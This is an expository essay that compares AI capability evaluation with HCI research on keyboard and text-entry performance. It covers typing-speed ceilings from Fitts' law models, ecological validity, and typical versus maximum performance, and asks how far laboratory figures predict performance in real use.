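# Does best-case test performance of AI systems predict performance in real use? A comparison with studies of keyboards and pointing devices

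## The question and the terms it needs

People who test phone keyboards usually do it in a quiet room. A volunteer reads a short phrase on the screen and types it as quickly and accurately as possible, while software records the time of every keystroke. Later the same person may use the same keyboard to answer a message on a crowded bus, holding the rail with one hand and composing the reply while typing.

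AI developers test their systems in a similar way. They give a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, a set of prepared tasks. They rewrite the prompt (the instructions the model receives) until the model does well. They may also let it try each task several times and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. An ordinary user types one vague request and accepts the first response.

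In both cases the published number comes from favourable conditions, but most people who rely on it care about ordinary use. Since mobile devices became common, researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, have argued over how well results from favourable conditions predict performance in ordinary ones. People who test AI systems now face the same question.

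A *laboratory figure* is a speed, error rate or score measured under conditions that the tester chose and controlled, whether or not in an actual laboratory. For example, a model's score on 500 programming problems that its developer picked is a laboratory figure. *Field performance* is what the same keyboard or model achieves in ordinary use, on tasks that its users bring. Examples are the speed of messages typed on a bus and the share of a company's own programming requests that the model completes correctly.

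The *lab-to-field gap* is laboratory performance minus field performance on the same measure. If someone copies phrases at 40 words per minute in the laboratory and writes messages at 31 in daily use, the gap is 9 words per minute. If the same person wrote messages at 44, perhaps because they consisted of short familiar phrases, the gap would be −4. A common measure is often missing. If a developer measures the share of programs that pass automatic checks and a company measures the share that its staff accept, the difference between the two shares has no clear meaning.

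A *capability evaluation* tests what an AI system can do, for example by giving it 100 faulty programs and counting how many it repairs. Testers therefore try to get the best performance they can out of the system, a process they call *elicitation*.

### How researchers measure typing

The standard typing test is the *transcription task*, in which people copy given phrases. *Evaluation of Text Entry Techniques* (MacKenzie, 2007) describes a set of 500 English phrases that MacKenzie and William Soukoreff made for this task. The phrases are 16 to 43 characters long, and their letter frequencies closely match those of English in general (a correlation of .954).

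Testers report speed in *words per minute* (WPM), where a "word" is any five characters, including spaces and punctuation. MacKenzie's example is "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", which has 43 characters. Someone who enters it in 45 seconds has typed 43/5 = 8.6 words in 0.75 minutes, or about 11.5 WPM.

The *uncorrected error rate* is the share of characters still wrong when the typist has finished. In *Text Entry for Mobile Computing*, MacKenzie and Soukoreff (2002) give the example of a typist who is meant to type "the quick brown fox" but leaves "the quxxi brown fox". This could be counted as three wrong letters, or as two extra letters and two missing ones. They prefer the count with the fewest errors, so 3 of 19 characters are wrong and the rate is 15.8%. The rate excludes slips that the typist fixed along the way, but these still take extra keystrokes and time. For example,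 a 25-character phrase with two slips, each fixed with a backspace and the right letter, takes 29 keystrokes. Speed and errors should be reported together because people type faster when they care less about mistakes, so speed alone can make a keyboard look better than it is.

Hardly anyone copies phrases on a phone outside an experiment. MacKenzie acknowledges that composing text is closer to typical use but still recommends copying. When people compose, they pause to think about what to say, which adds time unrelated to the keyboard. The tester also cannot control which letters and words they use, or reliably spot errors without knowing what they meant to write. As a compromise, many experimenters show a phrase, ask the person to memorise it, and hide it before typing begins.

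Laboratory tests may be a poor guide to everyday use, but they are much better than the inventors' impressions they replaced. In 1998 the inventor of Quikwriting, a stylus-based method of entering text, reported from experience that practised users found it about three times faster than Graffiti, the simplified handwriting used on Palm handheld computers. MacKenzie recounts that when other researchers tested Quikwriting, newcomers managed 4 WPM and reached 16 after five hours of practice. In separate tests of Graffiti, users started at 7 to 10 WPM and rose above 20.

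The same measures are harder to interpret outside the laboratory. In *Mobile Text Entry Behaviour in Lab and In-the-Wild studies*, Komninos, Katsaris and colleagues give the example of a passenger typing a message while standing on a bus. The passenger is also minding the other passengers, trying not to fall, looking out for the stop and dismissing notifications. All of this affects typing speed, and no researcher can record all of it. Komninos and colleagues conclude that comparing WPM in the field with WPM in the laboratory would be methodologically wrong. They distrust field error rates as well. Since nobody prescribed the text, a deleted word may be a mistake or a change of mind, and an apparent misspelling may be slang that the writer intended.

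The objection is strong for anyone who wants to isolate the keyboard's effect, but weaker for someone who wants to know how fast people will actually write with it, since the swaying bus is part of the conditions they care about. It does show that measuring a gap is not enough to tell how much of it is due to the keyboard, the bus or the writer's hesitation.

### Ecological validity and its neighbours

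HCI researchers usually discuss the difference between the quiet room and the bus in terms of *ecological validity*, which is how closely a study's conditions and tasks resemble those to which people want to apply its results. Carter, Mankoff and colleagues (2008) use the term this way in *Exiting the cleanroom*, where they call for design decisions based on how a system performs in actual experience.

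"Ecological validity" originally had a much narrower meaning. The psychologist Egon Brunswik used it for the correlation between a cue and the thing the cue indicates, so it described cues rather than experiments. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* (Holleman, Hooge and two co-authors, 2020) illustrates this with guessing a stranger's age from hair colour, skin, posture and clothing. Across many strangers, grey hair correlates with age to some degree, and that correlation is its ecological validity as a cue to age. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) gives the example of a judge deciding on bail, who cannot observe whether the defendant will abscond and has to rely on imperfect cues, such as the defendant's ties to the community.

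Brunswik did worry about unrealistic experiments. In the rat studies of his day, food might always be behind a black door and never behind a white one, so the door's colour predicted the food with a certainty that is rare in nature. His remedy had another name, *representative design*. The experimenter first defines the population of situations to which the result should apply, then samples situations from it, just as researchers are supposed to sample people. In a 1944 study that Dhami and colleagues describe, an experimenter followed a student through her daily routine over four weeks, stopped her at random moments in 180 situations, and asked her to estimate the size of whatever object was in front of her. Few psychologists took up the method, perhaps partly because it takes so much work.

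Later writers merged the two ideas. According to *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020), most of them then stopped defining either. Researchers call stimuli, tasks, settings, results and even theories ecologically valid, but they seldom say by what criteria, and they often use the term as a "blunt weapon" against other people's experiments. Holleman and colleagues agree with Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, that "the real world" means nothing until someone specifies which part of it. They want psychologists to study attention in particular situations, such as baking a cake or sitting in a waiting room, rather than "real-world attention" in general.

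Some writers accept the newer usage. The entry on the term in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, criticizes its use as a formality or a means of attack but accepts that meanings change as ideas develop. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, traces the newer sense to the psychologist Martin Orne and holds that both senses are legitimate, because an experiment's validity depends on the validity of its cues.

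The newer sense is usable if one specifies which parts of a test resemble real use. Komninos and colleagues mention a study in which people copied phrases during their daily lives whenever their phones prompted them. A single rating of "high" or "low" would hide the fact that the setting was natural but the task was artificial. Claims about AI need the same precision. A claim that a model works "in the real world" is hard to check, but if the claim is that it drafts acceptable replies to insurance complaints, a tester knows which situations to sample.

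Resemblance also differs from prediction. Clinicians who test memory and attention use *ecological validity* in a third common sense, to mean how well a patient's test results predict behaviour in everyday settings. *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, an overview of tests for people with schizophrenia, treats resemblance as a separate dimension that rests on judgement rather than measurement. A lifelike test could predict everyday behaviour less well than an artificial one. For both keyboards and AI systems, resemblance is at best a reason to expect that a test will predict well, and one still has to check whether it does.

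Two related terms are often confused with this one. *External validity* is the extent to which a result generalises to other people and situations. If method A gives 12 WPM and method B gives 15 in an experiment, external validity concerns whether B would also be faster for other typists elsewhere. (*Internal validity* concerns whether the methods caused the difference. MacKenzie points out that experimenters tend to lose some of one when they increase the other, because holding conditions fixed makes causes clearer but narrows the range of conditions tested.) *Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

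Suppose an employer has job applicants copy phrases on their own phones and reports the result as "writing ability". Applicants who copy quickly in the test may well copy quickly at home and at work too, so the result generalises and the test has external validity. But it lacks construct validity, because copying takes no ideas or judgement about words and so doesn't measure whether they can write. An AI test with "reasoning" in its name would have the same defect if a model could pass it by recalling answers from its training data.

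### The "worth the hassle" dispute

Testing in the field is the obvious remedy if the laboratory differs so much from ordinary use. Researchers in mobile computing argued for ten years about whether field testing is worth the trouble. The argument began with *Is it Worth the Hassle?* (Kjeldskov, Skov and colleagues, 2004), which tested a handheld patient record that changed its display as a nurse moved around a hospital. Six nurses used it in a laboratory with beds, a corridor and students playing the patients. Another six used it on a real ward during their morning work. The researchers then listed every usability problem they found in videos of the sessions, meaning anything in the design that got in a nurse's way.

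The laboratory and ward studies together found 37 problems. The laboratory study found 36 and the ward study found 23, so the laboratory study missed only one problem that the ward study found. The laboratory study took 34 person-hours and the ward study took 65. Kjeldskov and colleagues concluded that testing in the field added very little if the laboratory recreated the important parts of the setting.

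This comparison calls for caution. The laboratory sessions lasted 20 to 40 minutes and followed assigned tasks, while those on the ward averaged 15 minutes and followed whatever work came up that morning, so the nurses in the laboratory had more time to run into problems. Each setting also had only six people. And the laboratory was unusually lifelike, much more so than a test in which a volunteer copies phrases at a desk.

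A 2006 reply had "It's Worth the Hassle!" in its title, and another in 2007 argued that laboratory methods miss the richness of real settings, where even the time of year can alter people's experience of a device. Other work supported laboratory testing, including a study with 20 people in each setting that found no difference in the number of problems identified. Sun and May (2013), in *A comparison of field-based and lab-based experiments to evaluate user experience*, tested a mobile service for large sports events. They recommended the laboratory for finding faults in the interface and the field for studying the wider factors that decide whether people accept a service.

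Kjeldskov and Skov (2014), in *Was it Worth the Hassle?*, returned to the dispute by reviewing 153 publications that had cited the original 2004 paper. Only 16 of them compared laboratory and field by experiment, and none repeated the original study. Researchers also disagreed about what counted as the field. Some used a train or a city centre at rush hour, while one team used the area just outside its own research building. The 2006 group that had declared the hassle worthwhile ran its "field" test in a school warehouse made to resemble a workplace. Kjeldskov and Skov gave up on a general verdict and argued that researchers should ask when and how to go into the field. They also wanted researchers to stop comparing methods by counting usability problems. This matters for keyboards and AI systems because nobody can tell from even a complete list of faults how fast people will type or how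 often a model will succeed.

### Who needs the answer

When to run a field study depends on what readers of laboratory results want to know, which varies. A buyer choosing between two keyboards or two AI models mainly needs the one that does better in the test to also do better in use. It matters little to the buyer if both scores are too high by the same amount.

An employer deciding how many people to assign to a job faces a harder problem. If a model completes 80% of test tasks but only 50% of the firm's own tasks, a staffing plan based on the 80% figure will leave a lot of work undone, even if the firm bought the best model available.

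Safety evaluators try to find out whether an AI system could help someone do serious harm. They have reason to measure best-case performance, because one skilled and patient user may be enough to cause the harm, however the system responds to the average user's vague request. They worry that a test will understate what a skilled user could get out of the system.

Regulators may have to set rules for releasing a new system before there is any data on its performance in real use. Those rules have to rest largely on laboratory figures, often the developer's own, and a mistake could hold back a useful system or let a dangerous one through.

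## What an upper bound is, and four things it could predict

A laboratory figure of 60 WPM can be an upper bound on typing speed on a bus even if nobody there reaches it, as long as nobody types faster. Whether that holds depends on how researchers arrived at the figure.

People use "upper bound" for three kinds of figure. A researcher can calculate a ceiling from a model, for example by working out how quickly a thumb travels between keys and assuming that the typist never pauses. A tester can report the best result observed, such as the fastest of 200 typing sessions, or an average under ideal conditions, such as the mean speed of 20 practised people copying easy phrases in a quiet room.

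Only a calculated ceiling is meant as a limit that nothing can exceed. A record isn't such a limit, since testing more people for longer tends to produce a higher one. An average isn't a limit even for the people who took the test, since some of them were faster than the average unless they all typed at the same speed.

### How to calculate a typing ceiling

Calculated ceilings for typing start from *Fitts' law*, which the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1954. It gives the time people need for a quick, aimed movement to a target. HCI researchers usually write it as

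MT = a + b log₂(D/W + 1)

where

- MT is the movement time, usually in milliseconds (ms);
- D is the distance to the target;
- W is the width of the target;
- a is the time the action takes when there is no distance to cover, as when someone presses the same key again;
- b is the extra time for each additional unit of difficulty.

The difficulty of hitting a target is log₂(D/W + 1), measured in bits, where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. The logarithm is the power to which 2 must be raised to give the number in brackets, so log₂ 4 is 2 and log₂ 8 is 3. Targets are harder to hit when they are farther away or smaller, and only the ratio of distance to width matters.

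Researchers have to find a and b by experiment. *Predicting Text Entry Speed on Mobile Phones* (Silfverberg, MacKenzie and Korhonen, 2000) reports such an experiment for the 12-key phones of the time. Twelve volunteers, most of them Nokia employees, pressed two keys alternately with one thumb for ten seconds, as fast as they could without making errors, before moving to another pair. The formula fitted their times closely (a correlation of .97), with a = 176 ms and b = 64 ms per bit.

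Suppose the next key is 21 mm away and 7 mm high. Silfverberg and colleagues used the smaller of a key's height and width for W, which here is the height. Then D/W + 1 is 4, the difficulty is 2 bits, and the predicted time for the thumb is 176 + 2 × 64 = 304 ms. If the key were only 3 mm high, the difficulty would be 3 bits and the time 368 ms.

To get from single movements to typing speed, one needs to know how often each movement occurs. English writers type h after t all the time and hardly ever type x after q, so the trip from t to h should count for much more. With 26 letters and the space there are 27 × 27 = 729 possible pairs. Silfverberg and colleagues multiplied the time for each pair by the pair's share of ordinary English text and added up the results, which gives the average time per character:

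average time = sum over all pairs of (share of the pair × time for the pair)

In a hypothetical language with only two pairs, one makes up 75% of all text and takes 0.2 seconds, and the other makes up 25% and takes 0.4 seconds. The average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.25 seconds per character. That is 240 characters a minute, or 48 WPM at five characters per word.

The time for a pair also depends on the input method. A 12-key phone has three or four letters on most keys. With *multi-tap*, the user presses a key repeatedly to choose a letter, so c takes three presses of the 2 key. With *T9*, a form of predictive text, the user presses each key once and the software picks the most likely matching word from a dictionary. For typing with one thumb, Silfverberg and colleagues calculated 24.5 WPM for multi-tap and 40.6 for T9.

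These figures cover only finger movement, not the time spent finding a key, fixing a mistake or checking that T9 has chosen the right word. Silfverberg and colleagues estimated that T9 would fall from 40.6 to 35 WPM if users looked at half of their words for half a second each. They also had a colleague who used multi-tap a great deal type the sentence about the quick brown fox. This person reached 21.0 WPM with multi-tap and 32.9 with T9. Both speeds were below the calculated figures, as expected of upper bounds, but the test involved only one person and one sentence.

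Pagers and phones with a miniature version of the full computer keyboard needed a different calculation, because people type on them with both thumbs. MacKenzie and Soukoreff (2002) supplied one in *A Model of Two-Thumb Text Entry*. While one thumb presses a letter, the other can already be moving to the next, so the time for a letter depends on more than the letter before it. MacKenzie and Soukoreff therefore worked with whole words, using the 9,022 most frequent in a large collection of British English.

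They gave each thumb half of the keyboard. If one thumb types two letters in a row, the second letter takes the full movement time predicted by Fitts' law. If the thumbs alternate, the second thumb can press its key only once it has reached the key and at least 88 ms have passed since the previous keystroke. They chose 88 ms because one thumb needs 176 ms to press the same key again, and they reasoned that two thumbs can tap about twice as fast as one.

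Suppose the right thumb has just pressed the space bar before the word "the" and needs 300 ms to reach h. The left thumb presses t 160 ms after the space. The 88 ms rule would allow h at 248 ms, but the right thumb doesn't arrive until 300 ms. So h follows t by 140 ms, which is less than half the right thumb's travel time.

MacKenzie and Soukoreff calculated a time for every word in this way, weighted it by the word's frequency and got 60.74 WPM, which they called "a peak rate for experts".

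The two decimal places suggest more precision than the inputs allow. Nobody had measured Fitts' law for thumbs on a miniature keyboard, so MacKenzie and Soukoreff borrowed a and b from the 12-key phone. They then tested how much the upper bound depended on such choices. Cutting b by half raised it to 76.44 WPM, and raising b by half lowered it to 50.37. Changing b by up to 20% in either direction moved the upper bound by less than 10%. The choice of words had almost no effect, but always pressing the space bar with the left thumb lowered the upper bound to 49.92 WPM.

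### Typists who beat the ceiling

Clarkson, Clawson and colleagues (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Typing Rates on mini-QWERTY Keyboards*, tested the figure by training people. Their final sample was 14 volunteers who had used a miniature keyboard at most once before. Each copied phrases for 20 sessions of 20 minutes and was paid according to speed and accuracy. For example, someone who typed at 60 WPM with 92% accuracy earned $6.90 for the session. Their average speed rose from 31.72 WPM in the first session to 60.03 WPM in the last.

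That is weaker confirmation of 60.74 than it looks, because the volunteers typed on keyboards made by Dell and Targus, while MacKenzie and Soukoreff had measured a Sharp. When Clarkson and colleagues repeated the calculation for the Dell keyboard, they got a ceiling of 57.89 WPM. Three of the seven people who used that keyboard exceeded this ceiling, in 23 sessions between them. The fastest session averaged 74.69 WPM. The mean of all seven Dell typists in the last session was 58.61, slightly above the ceiling. They reached these speeds despite making mistakes, for which the calculation allowed no time.

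The Dell keyboard therefore has an "upper bound" of each kind: a calculated ceiling of about 58, an average under ideal conditions of about 59 and a best result of about 75. Only the calculated ceiling was presented as a limit that people would not exceed, and they exceeded it with less than seven hours of practice.

Part of the reason is that a and b come from the line that best fits the movements of twelve people, so anyone whose thumbs are quicker than the group's average can beat the result. A true upper bound would have to use the fastest possible movements rather than typical ones. Clarkson and colleagues also suspected that the key sizes were partly responsible. The keys were ovals, tilted so that the long side lay along the thumb's path, which may have made them easier to hit than the calculation assumed.

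The same researchers later compared the predicted and actual times for individual movements on the Dell keyboard (Clarkson, Lyons and colleagues, 2007, *Revisiting and Validating a Model of Two–Thumb Text Entry*). When one thumb typed two letters in a row, people were faster than predicted, by 24 ms for the left thumb and 38 ms for the right. When the thumbs alternated, people were slower than predicted, by 73 ms going from left to right and 126 ms going from right to left. The overall prediction had been close to the typists' average because these errors partly cancelled.

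The researchers suspected that typists did not keep each thumb to its own half of the keyboard, but typed v, b, g and y, which lie near the middle, with whichever thumb was handier. In the original calculation for the word "nags", the left thumb types a, g and s in a row, for a total of 1.11 seconds. If the right thumb types the g after the n, the left thumb can go straight from a to s, and the word takes 0.57 seconds. The revised model lets either thumb press those four keys, which raises the prediction for the Dell keyboard from 57.88 to 60.51 WPM.

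The revision clearly improved the account of how people type. The revised model's errors on individual movements were about 10% smaller than the original's for the Dell keyboard and 8% smaller for the Targus, even though the revision used no Targus data. But the original model predicted overall speed on the Targus more accurately, despite describing the thumbs less well. It predicts 57.95 WPM and the revised model predicts 60.62, while the Targus typists averaged 58.74 in their last session, according to the later paper.

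The revision did not restore the ceiling, as 74.69 is still far above 60.51. By 2007 Clarkson and colleagues were describing the model's output as the speed of an average expert. That reading is sensible, and it turns the calculated ceiling into an estimate of average speed under ideal conditions.

### Level, ranking, trend and limit

A figure that fails as a ceiling may still be useful for something else. There are four things that one might hope to predict from it:

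- the *level*, meaning the value that people will see in ordinary use;
- the *ranking*, meaning which of several systems will do better;
- the *trend*, meaning how fast performance improves from one version to the next;
- the *limit*, meaning the most that could happen.

Here is an invented example with three keyboards.

| Keyboard | Laboratory (WPM) | Everyday use (WPM) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 35 |
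| B | 40 | 28 |
| C | 30 | 21 |

The keyboards rank exactly the same in everyday use as in the laboratory, so a buyer who picks A because of its laboratory ranking has chosen well. But every keyboard is 30% slower in everyday use, so the laboratory speeds can't be taken as everyday speeds. Correcting for the loss would require measuring everyday speed on at least some of the keyboards and finding that the loss was much the same for each.

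Suppose the maker of A releases a new version that reaches 60 WPM in the laboratory and 36 in everyday use. The laboratory ranking is still right, because the new version is the fastest of the four in both settings. But laboratory speed rose by 20% and everyday speed by less than 3%, so the laboratory trend was a poor guide to the everyday trend. Suppose also that someone who sends the same few messages all day types them on keyboard C at 45 WPM. C's laboratory average was only 30 WPM, so that average was not an upper limit on speed in everyday use, even though it was useful for ranking.

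A test can predict each system's performance closely and still rank the systems wrongly. If two keyboards score 41 and 40 WPM in the laboratory and 40 and 41 WPM in everyday use, each forecast is off by only 1 WPM, but the ranking is reversed. Small differences between leading systems in a test may therefore not hold in real use.

Researchers who use driving simulators have long made a similar distinction. A simulator has *absolute validity* for speed if people drive as fast in it as they do on the road. It has *relative validity* if a change in conditions has the same kind of effect in both places. Suppose drivers slow from 100 to 90 km/h in a simulator when the lane narrows, and from 90 to 80 on a real road. The simulator speeds would be 10 km/h too high in both conditions, but they would correctly show that narrow lanes slow people down. Absolute validity concerns the level, while relative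 validity is close to ranking, although researchers often want the effect to be similar in size as well as in direction.

Keyboard designers mostly need the ranking. MacKenzie and Zhang (1999), in *The Design and Evaluation of a High-Performance Soft Keyboard*, used a calculated upper bound to arrange the letters of an on-screen keyboard. Their layout had a bound of 58.2 WPM, about 35% higher than the bound for QWERTY. People new to the layout began at 17.0 WPM, so the bound was far too high as a prediction of a new user's speed. It could still have correctly predicted which layout would be faster for people who had learned both.

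James and Reischel tested the same idea on multi-tap and T9 in *Text input for mobile devices* (2001). They compared people's measured speeds with the predictions of two models. Silfverberg and colleagues' model used Fitts' law, while Dunlop and Crossan's used a fixed 0.28 seconds for each key press plus some time for thinking. Butts and Cockburn list the measured and predicted speeds together in *Mobile Phone Text Entry* (2001), and the last column below is calculated from those numbers.

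| | Multi-tap (WPM) | T9 (WPM) | Advantage of T9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a fixed time per key press | 14.9 | 17.6 | 18% |
| Fitts' law model, index finger | 27.2 | 45.7 | 68% |
| Measured, novices | 7.98 | 9.09 | 14% |
| Measured, experts | 7.93 | 20.36 | 157% |

T9 was faster than multi-tap in both models and for both groups of people, so the ranking held. But the predicted speeds were far off. Even the experts reached less than half of the Fitts' law figure with T9 and less than a third with multi-tap. James and Reischel thought the models assumed an unrealistic degree of expertise, such as never making an error.

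The models predicted the size of T9's advantage no better than they predicted the level. A phone company deciding whether T9 was worth a licence fee could not have learned from either model whether customers would gain 14% or 157%. This bears on trends because, if we treat T9 as the next version of multi-tap, the models correctly predicted an improvement but got its size wrong.

The ranking was not entirely reliable either. In their own comparison, Butts and Cockburn found T9 significantly faster when every word in the test sentences was in its dictionary. When they mixed in sentences with other words, which users had to enter by switching to multi-tap, they found no significant difference. They still preferred T9, because it remembers new words once the user has entered them. But a test with only dictionary words would have shown a clear advantage that someone whose messages were full of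 nicknames and slang might not have noticed.

Adding delays that the models left out can bring the predicted level of speed closer to what people achieve. Pavlovych and Stuerzlinger, in *Modelling non-Expert Text Entry Speed on Phone Keypads*, examined records of novices typing and found that they spent an average of 906 ms thinking before the first press for each letter, several times as long as the movement took. Adding this and two shorter delays to the Fitts' law model lowered the prediction for multi-tap to 6.97 WPM and the one for T9 to 10.07 WPM, both close to the speeds of James and Reischel's novices. This is a fair test because the delays came from the typing of people other than those novices.

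Yet the corrected model still predicts a 44% advantage for T9, whereas the novices gained 14%. Its errors in predicting each method's speed are small, but they run in opposite directions, so they add up when we compare the two methods. The correction also becomes less accurate with practice, because people spend less time thinking. Pavlovych and Stuerzlinger estimated that the delay before a first press would shrink to about 200 ms by the 30th session, so a forecast for novices needs adjusting as they gain experience.

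### What people can do and what they usually do

Work psychologists faced the same problem when they tried to predict who would do a job well. In 1960 Lee Cronbach distinguished tests of *maximum performance*, which measure how well people do at their best, from tests of *typical performance*, which are used to investigate "not what the person can do but what he does".

In 1988 Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli applied the distinction to job performance. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) lists the conditions Sackett and his colleagues set out. Performance is at its maximum when people know that someone is evaluating them, have been told to try hard, and are evaluated for a short enough time to stay focused. It is typical when people are unaware of any evaluation, have not been told to do their very best,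 and are measured over a long period. Most cases lie in between. A typing test in a quiet room is near the maximum end, and a study that pays participants according to their typing speed is even nearer.

Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli studied supermarket cashiers. *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (Cascio and Aguinis, 2001) summarises the results: employees tended to perform at their maximum when they knew that someone was watching them closely, and at their typical level when they did not. The two measures correlated only slightly, and the cashiers who were fastest under observation were often not the fastest on an ordinary day. If every cashier had sped up by the same amount under observation, their ranking would have stayed the same.

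A low correlation in one company might be due to chance. In *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, Beus and Whitman (2012) pooled the results of many studies and estimated the correlation at .42, where 0 means no relation and 1 means each measure predicts the other exactly.

If both kinds of performance follow a bell curve, a correlation of .42 can be translated into rankings. Of two workers picked at random, the one who does better when watched will also do better in ordinary work about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A worker who beats 84% of colleagues when watched would be expected to beat about 66% of them in ordinary work. An employer who hires on maximum performance therefore does better than chance, but by much less than one would expect from the test scores.

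Cascio and Aguinis think hiring has long had a similar problem. Selection tests measure maximum performance, because applicants know they are being tested and that the test will soon be over, while supervisors' ratings cover months of ordinary work. This mismatch may help explain why employers struggle to find tests that account for more than a quarter of the differences in job performance.

Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, studied what changes when people know that someone is watching. They had 138 people look up the prices of computer parts on two retailers' websites for an hour and a half. The task was so dull that eight others left. The participants worked alone, with games and the rest of the internet available on the same computer. After about 45 minutes, the experimenter came back, watched for five minutes and left.

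Participants found 0.65 correct prices a minute before the experimenter's visit, 0.87 during it and 0.70 after it. A forecast of their ordinary output based on the visit would therefore have been 24 to 34% too high. Effort accounts for much of the change. Participants spent 82% of their time on the task during the visit, compared with 70% before and 59% after.

The ranking shifted as well. Output during the visit correlated .65 with output before it and .49 with output after it. By the same arithmetic as above, about 72% of pairs were in the same order during the visit as before it, and 66% were in the same order during the visit as after it. But the two unwatched periods correlated only .73 with each other, which corresponds to 76% of pairs, so people's order changes somewhat even when the conditions don't. Some of the remaining difference is probably luck, because at 0.87 prices a minute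 a participant finds only about four prices in five minutes, and one hard-to-find printer can lower the score considerably.

Still, knowledge mattered more under observation, when everyone was trying hard, and sustained effort mattered more when people were not being observed. Knowledge of computers and web searching correlated .50 with performance under observation, but only .33 before and .25 after. The share of time spent on the task correlated .41 with performance under observation, compared with .59 before and .55 after.

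The evidence on typical and maximum performance is weaker than the neat distinction between them suggests. Klehe and Latham quote Sackett's own judgement, from 2007, that few researchers had properly measured how strongly the two are related. Some studies measured different skills for each, or measured them at different times. Several used a worker's best result in ordinary conditions as the maximum, which is not the same as testing what the worker can do. Klehe and Latham also found mixed evidence on whether people perform better under maximum conditions. People did so in two laboratory experiments but not in another. Beus and Whitman found that the correlation varied with task complexity, type of measure and setting, so .42 is an average over quite different situations.

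The figure of .42 also may not apply directly to keyboards, because it describes the ranking of people, and people differ in how much harder they work when someone is watching. A keyboard test compares averages over many typists. If typists all try harder in the laboratory, but equally so on every keyboard, the ranking of keyboards stays the same even though the ranking of typists may change. The ranking of keyboards could change if one method depends more than another on the extra effort. T9 is a plausible case, because its users have to notice when the software has picked the wrong word, and a tired commuter may be less likely to check the screen than a volunteer who is trying to do well.

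## Typing measured in the laboratory and in daily life

Few researchers have measured typing both in the laboratory and in daily life. Komninos and colleagues listed 28 studies of smartphone typing from 2011 onwards, and nearly all of them had people copy phrases in a laboratory. Only three included typing elsewhere, and in two of those the participants didn't write their own text. In one they typed words that appeared in a game, and in the other they copied sentences whenever their phones prompted them.

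Until 2011, outside researchers could rarely replace the keyboard on an ordinary phone, so they had no good way to record everyday typing. Android, Google's phone operating system, then began to allow keyboards from other developers. Field studies remained rare, probably because participants have to give up their usual keyboard for one that may have fewer features, and have to trust researchers with a record of their private messages.

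### Copying sentences during an ordinary day

In prompted copying, people do the same task as in the laboratory, but in everyday surroundings. *Performance and user experience of touchscreen and gesture keyboards* (Reyal, Zhai and Kristensson, 2015) used this method to compare ordinary tapping on a touchscreen with *gesture typing*, in which the user slides a finger from letter to letter and lifts it only at the end of the word. In the first study, people came to a laboratory for ten sessions. In the second, participants installed an app on their own phones, and for four weeks it interrupted their day with short typing tests and questions about the experience.

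Because the app supplies the sentence, researchers know what the person meant to type and can count errors as they would in a laboratory. But people may copy a researcher's sentence more carefully than they write to a friend. Someone running for a train can also ignore the prompt, so the data may leave out the moments when typing is hardest.

Across both studies, average speeds ranged from 28 to 39 WPM, depending on the method and the user's experience, and people left 1.0 to 3.6% of characters wrong. These ranges combine laboratory and daily-life results, so we can't calculate the gap between the two settings from them, but we can limit it. Average speed in one setting can be at most 39% higher than in the other, while the error rate could be up to 3.6 times as high.

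### Free typing and the online test

*ResearchIME*, by Buschek, Bisinger and Alt, measured how fast people typed text of their own choosing. Thirty people, mostly students and on average 24 years old, used a research keyboard on their own phones for three weeks. To protect privacy, the software stored the time of every key press but kept the letters for only a small random sample of three-character snippets. The participants averaged 32.1 WPM. The 22 who sometimes typed with two thumbs averaged 36.8 WPM when they did so.

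The largest laboratory study to compare with this is *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019), in which 37,370 volunteers each copied 15 English sentences on their own phones through a typing-test website. They averaged 36.2 WPM and left 2.3% of characters wrong. Those who said they typed with two thumbs averaged 38.0 WPM. This counts as a laboratory study because the researchers chose the task and the text, although the volunteers could sit wherever they liked.

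For typing with two thumbs, the gap is then only 1.2 WPM, or about 3%. This estimate is uncertain because the field group had only 22 people. The 95% confidence interval for their average speed, the range of values reasonably compatible with the sample, is 31.8 to 41.7 WPM, so the gap could be anywhere from about −4 to 6 WPM.

The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to the setting. People who visit a typing-test website are probably more interested in typing than most. Of the more than 260,000 who started the test, only 19% finished it, and slow typists may have been more likely to give up. Palin and colleagues tried to correct for some of this by drawing a smaller sample that matched the United States population in age, sex and type of phone. Its average was almost the same, at 36.0 WPM, but this matching doesn't correct for an interest in typing.

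The more serious difficulty is that the two speeds measure slightly different things. Buschek and colleagues dropped every gap of more than four seconds between key presses, assuming the person had stopped to think or been distracted. Suppose someone types 100 characters at 350 milliseconds each and pauses once for ten seconds. Without the pause, the message takes 35 seconds, which is 34 WPM. With the pause, which the recipient also has to wait through, it takes 45 seconds, which is 27 WPM.

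Buschek and colleagues also seem to have left out the time spent deleting text. They counted only the key presses that entered a character and the time those presses took, so a letter that someone typed and then deleted would still raise the total. Palin and colleagues counted only the text that remained, and they included the time spent fixing it. With two thumbs, 7.6% of key presses in the field study were deletions. If each deletion removes one character and takes as long as any other press, 100 presses leave about 85 characters, and 36.8 WPM falls to about 31. The gap between the two studies would then be 7 WPM rather than 1.

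Another difference has the opposite effect and makes everyday typing look slower than it was. For the field figure, Buschek and colleagues left out words that the software had corrected automatically or that people had picked from the suggestions above the keyboard, because these add several characters with a single touch. The laboratory figure includes whatever help the online volunteers got from their phones. Volunteers who used only automatic correction averaged 43.4 WPM, compared with 34.8 for those who used no aids.

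This exclusion made a large difference for one person in the field study. Measured by key presses alone, this person was the slowest of the 30 typists, at 15.6 WPM, but they also used suggestions the most, accepting one every 11 key presses. When Buschek and colleagues included the suggested words, the person's speed rose to 34.5 WPM, above the group's average for plain typing.

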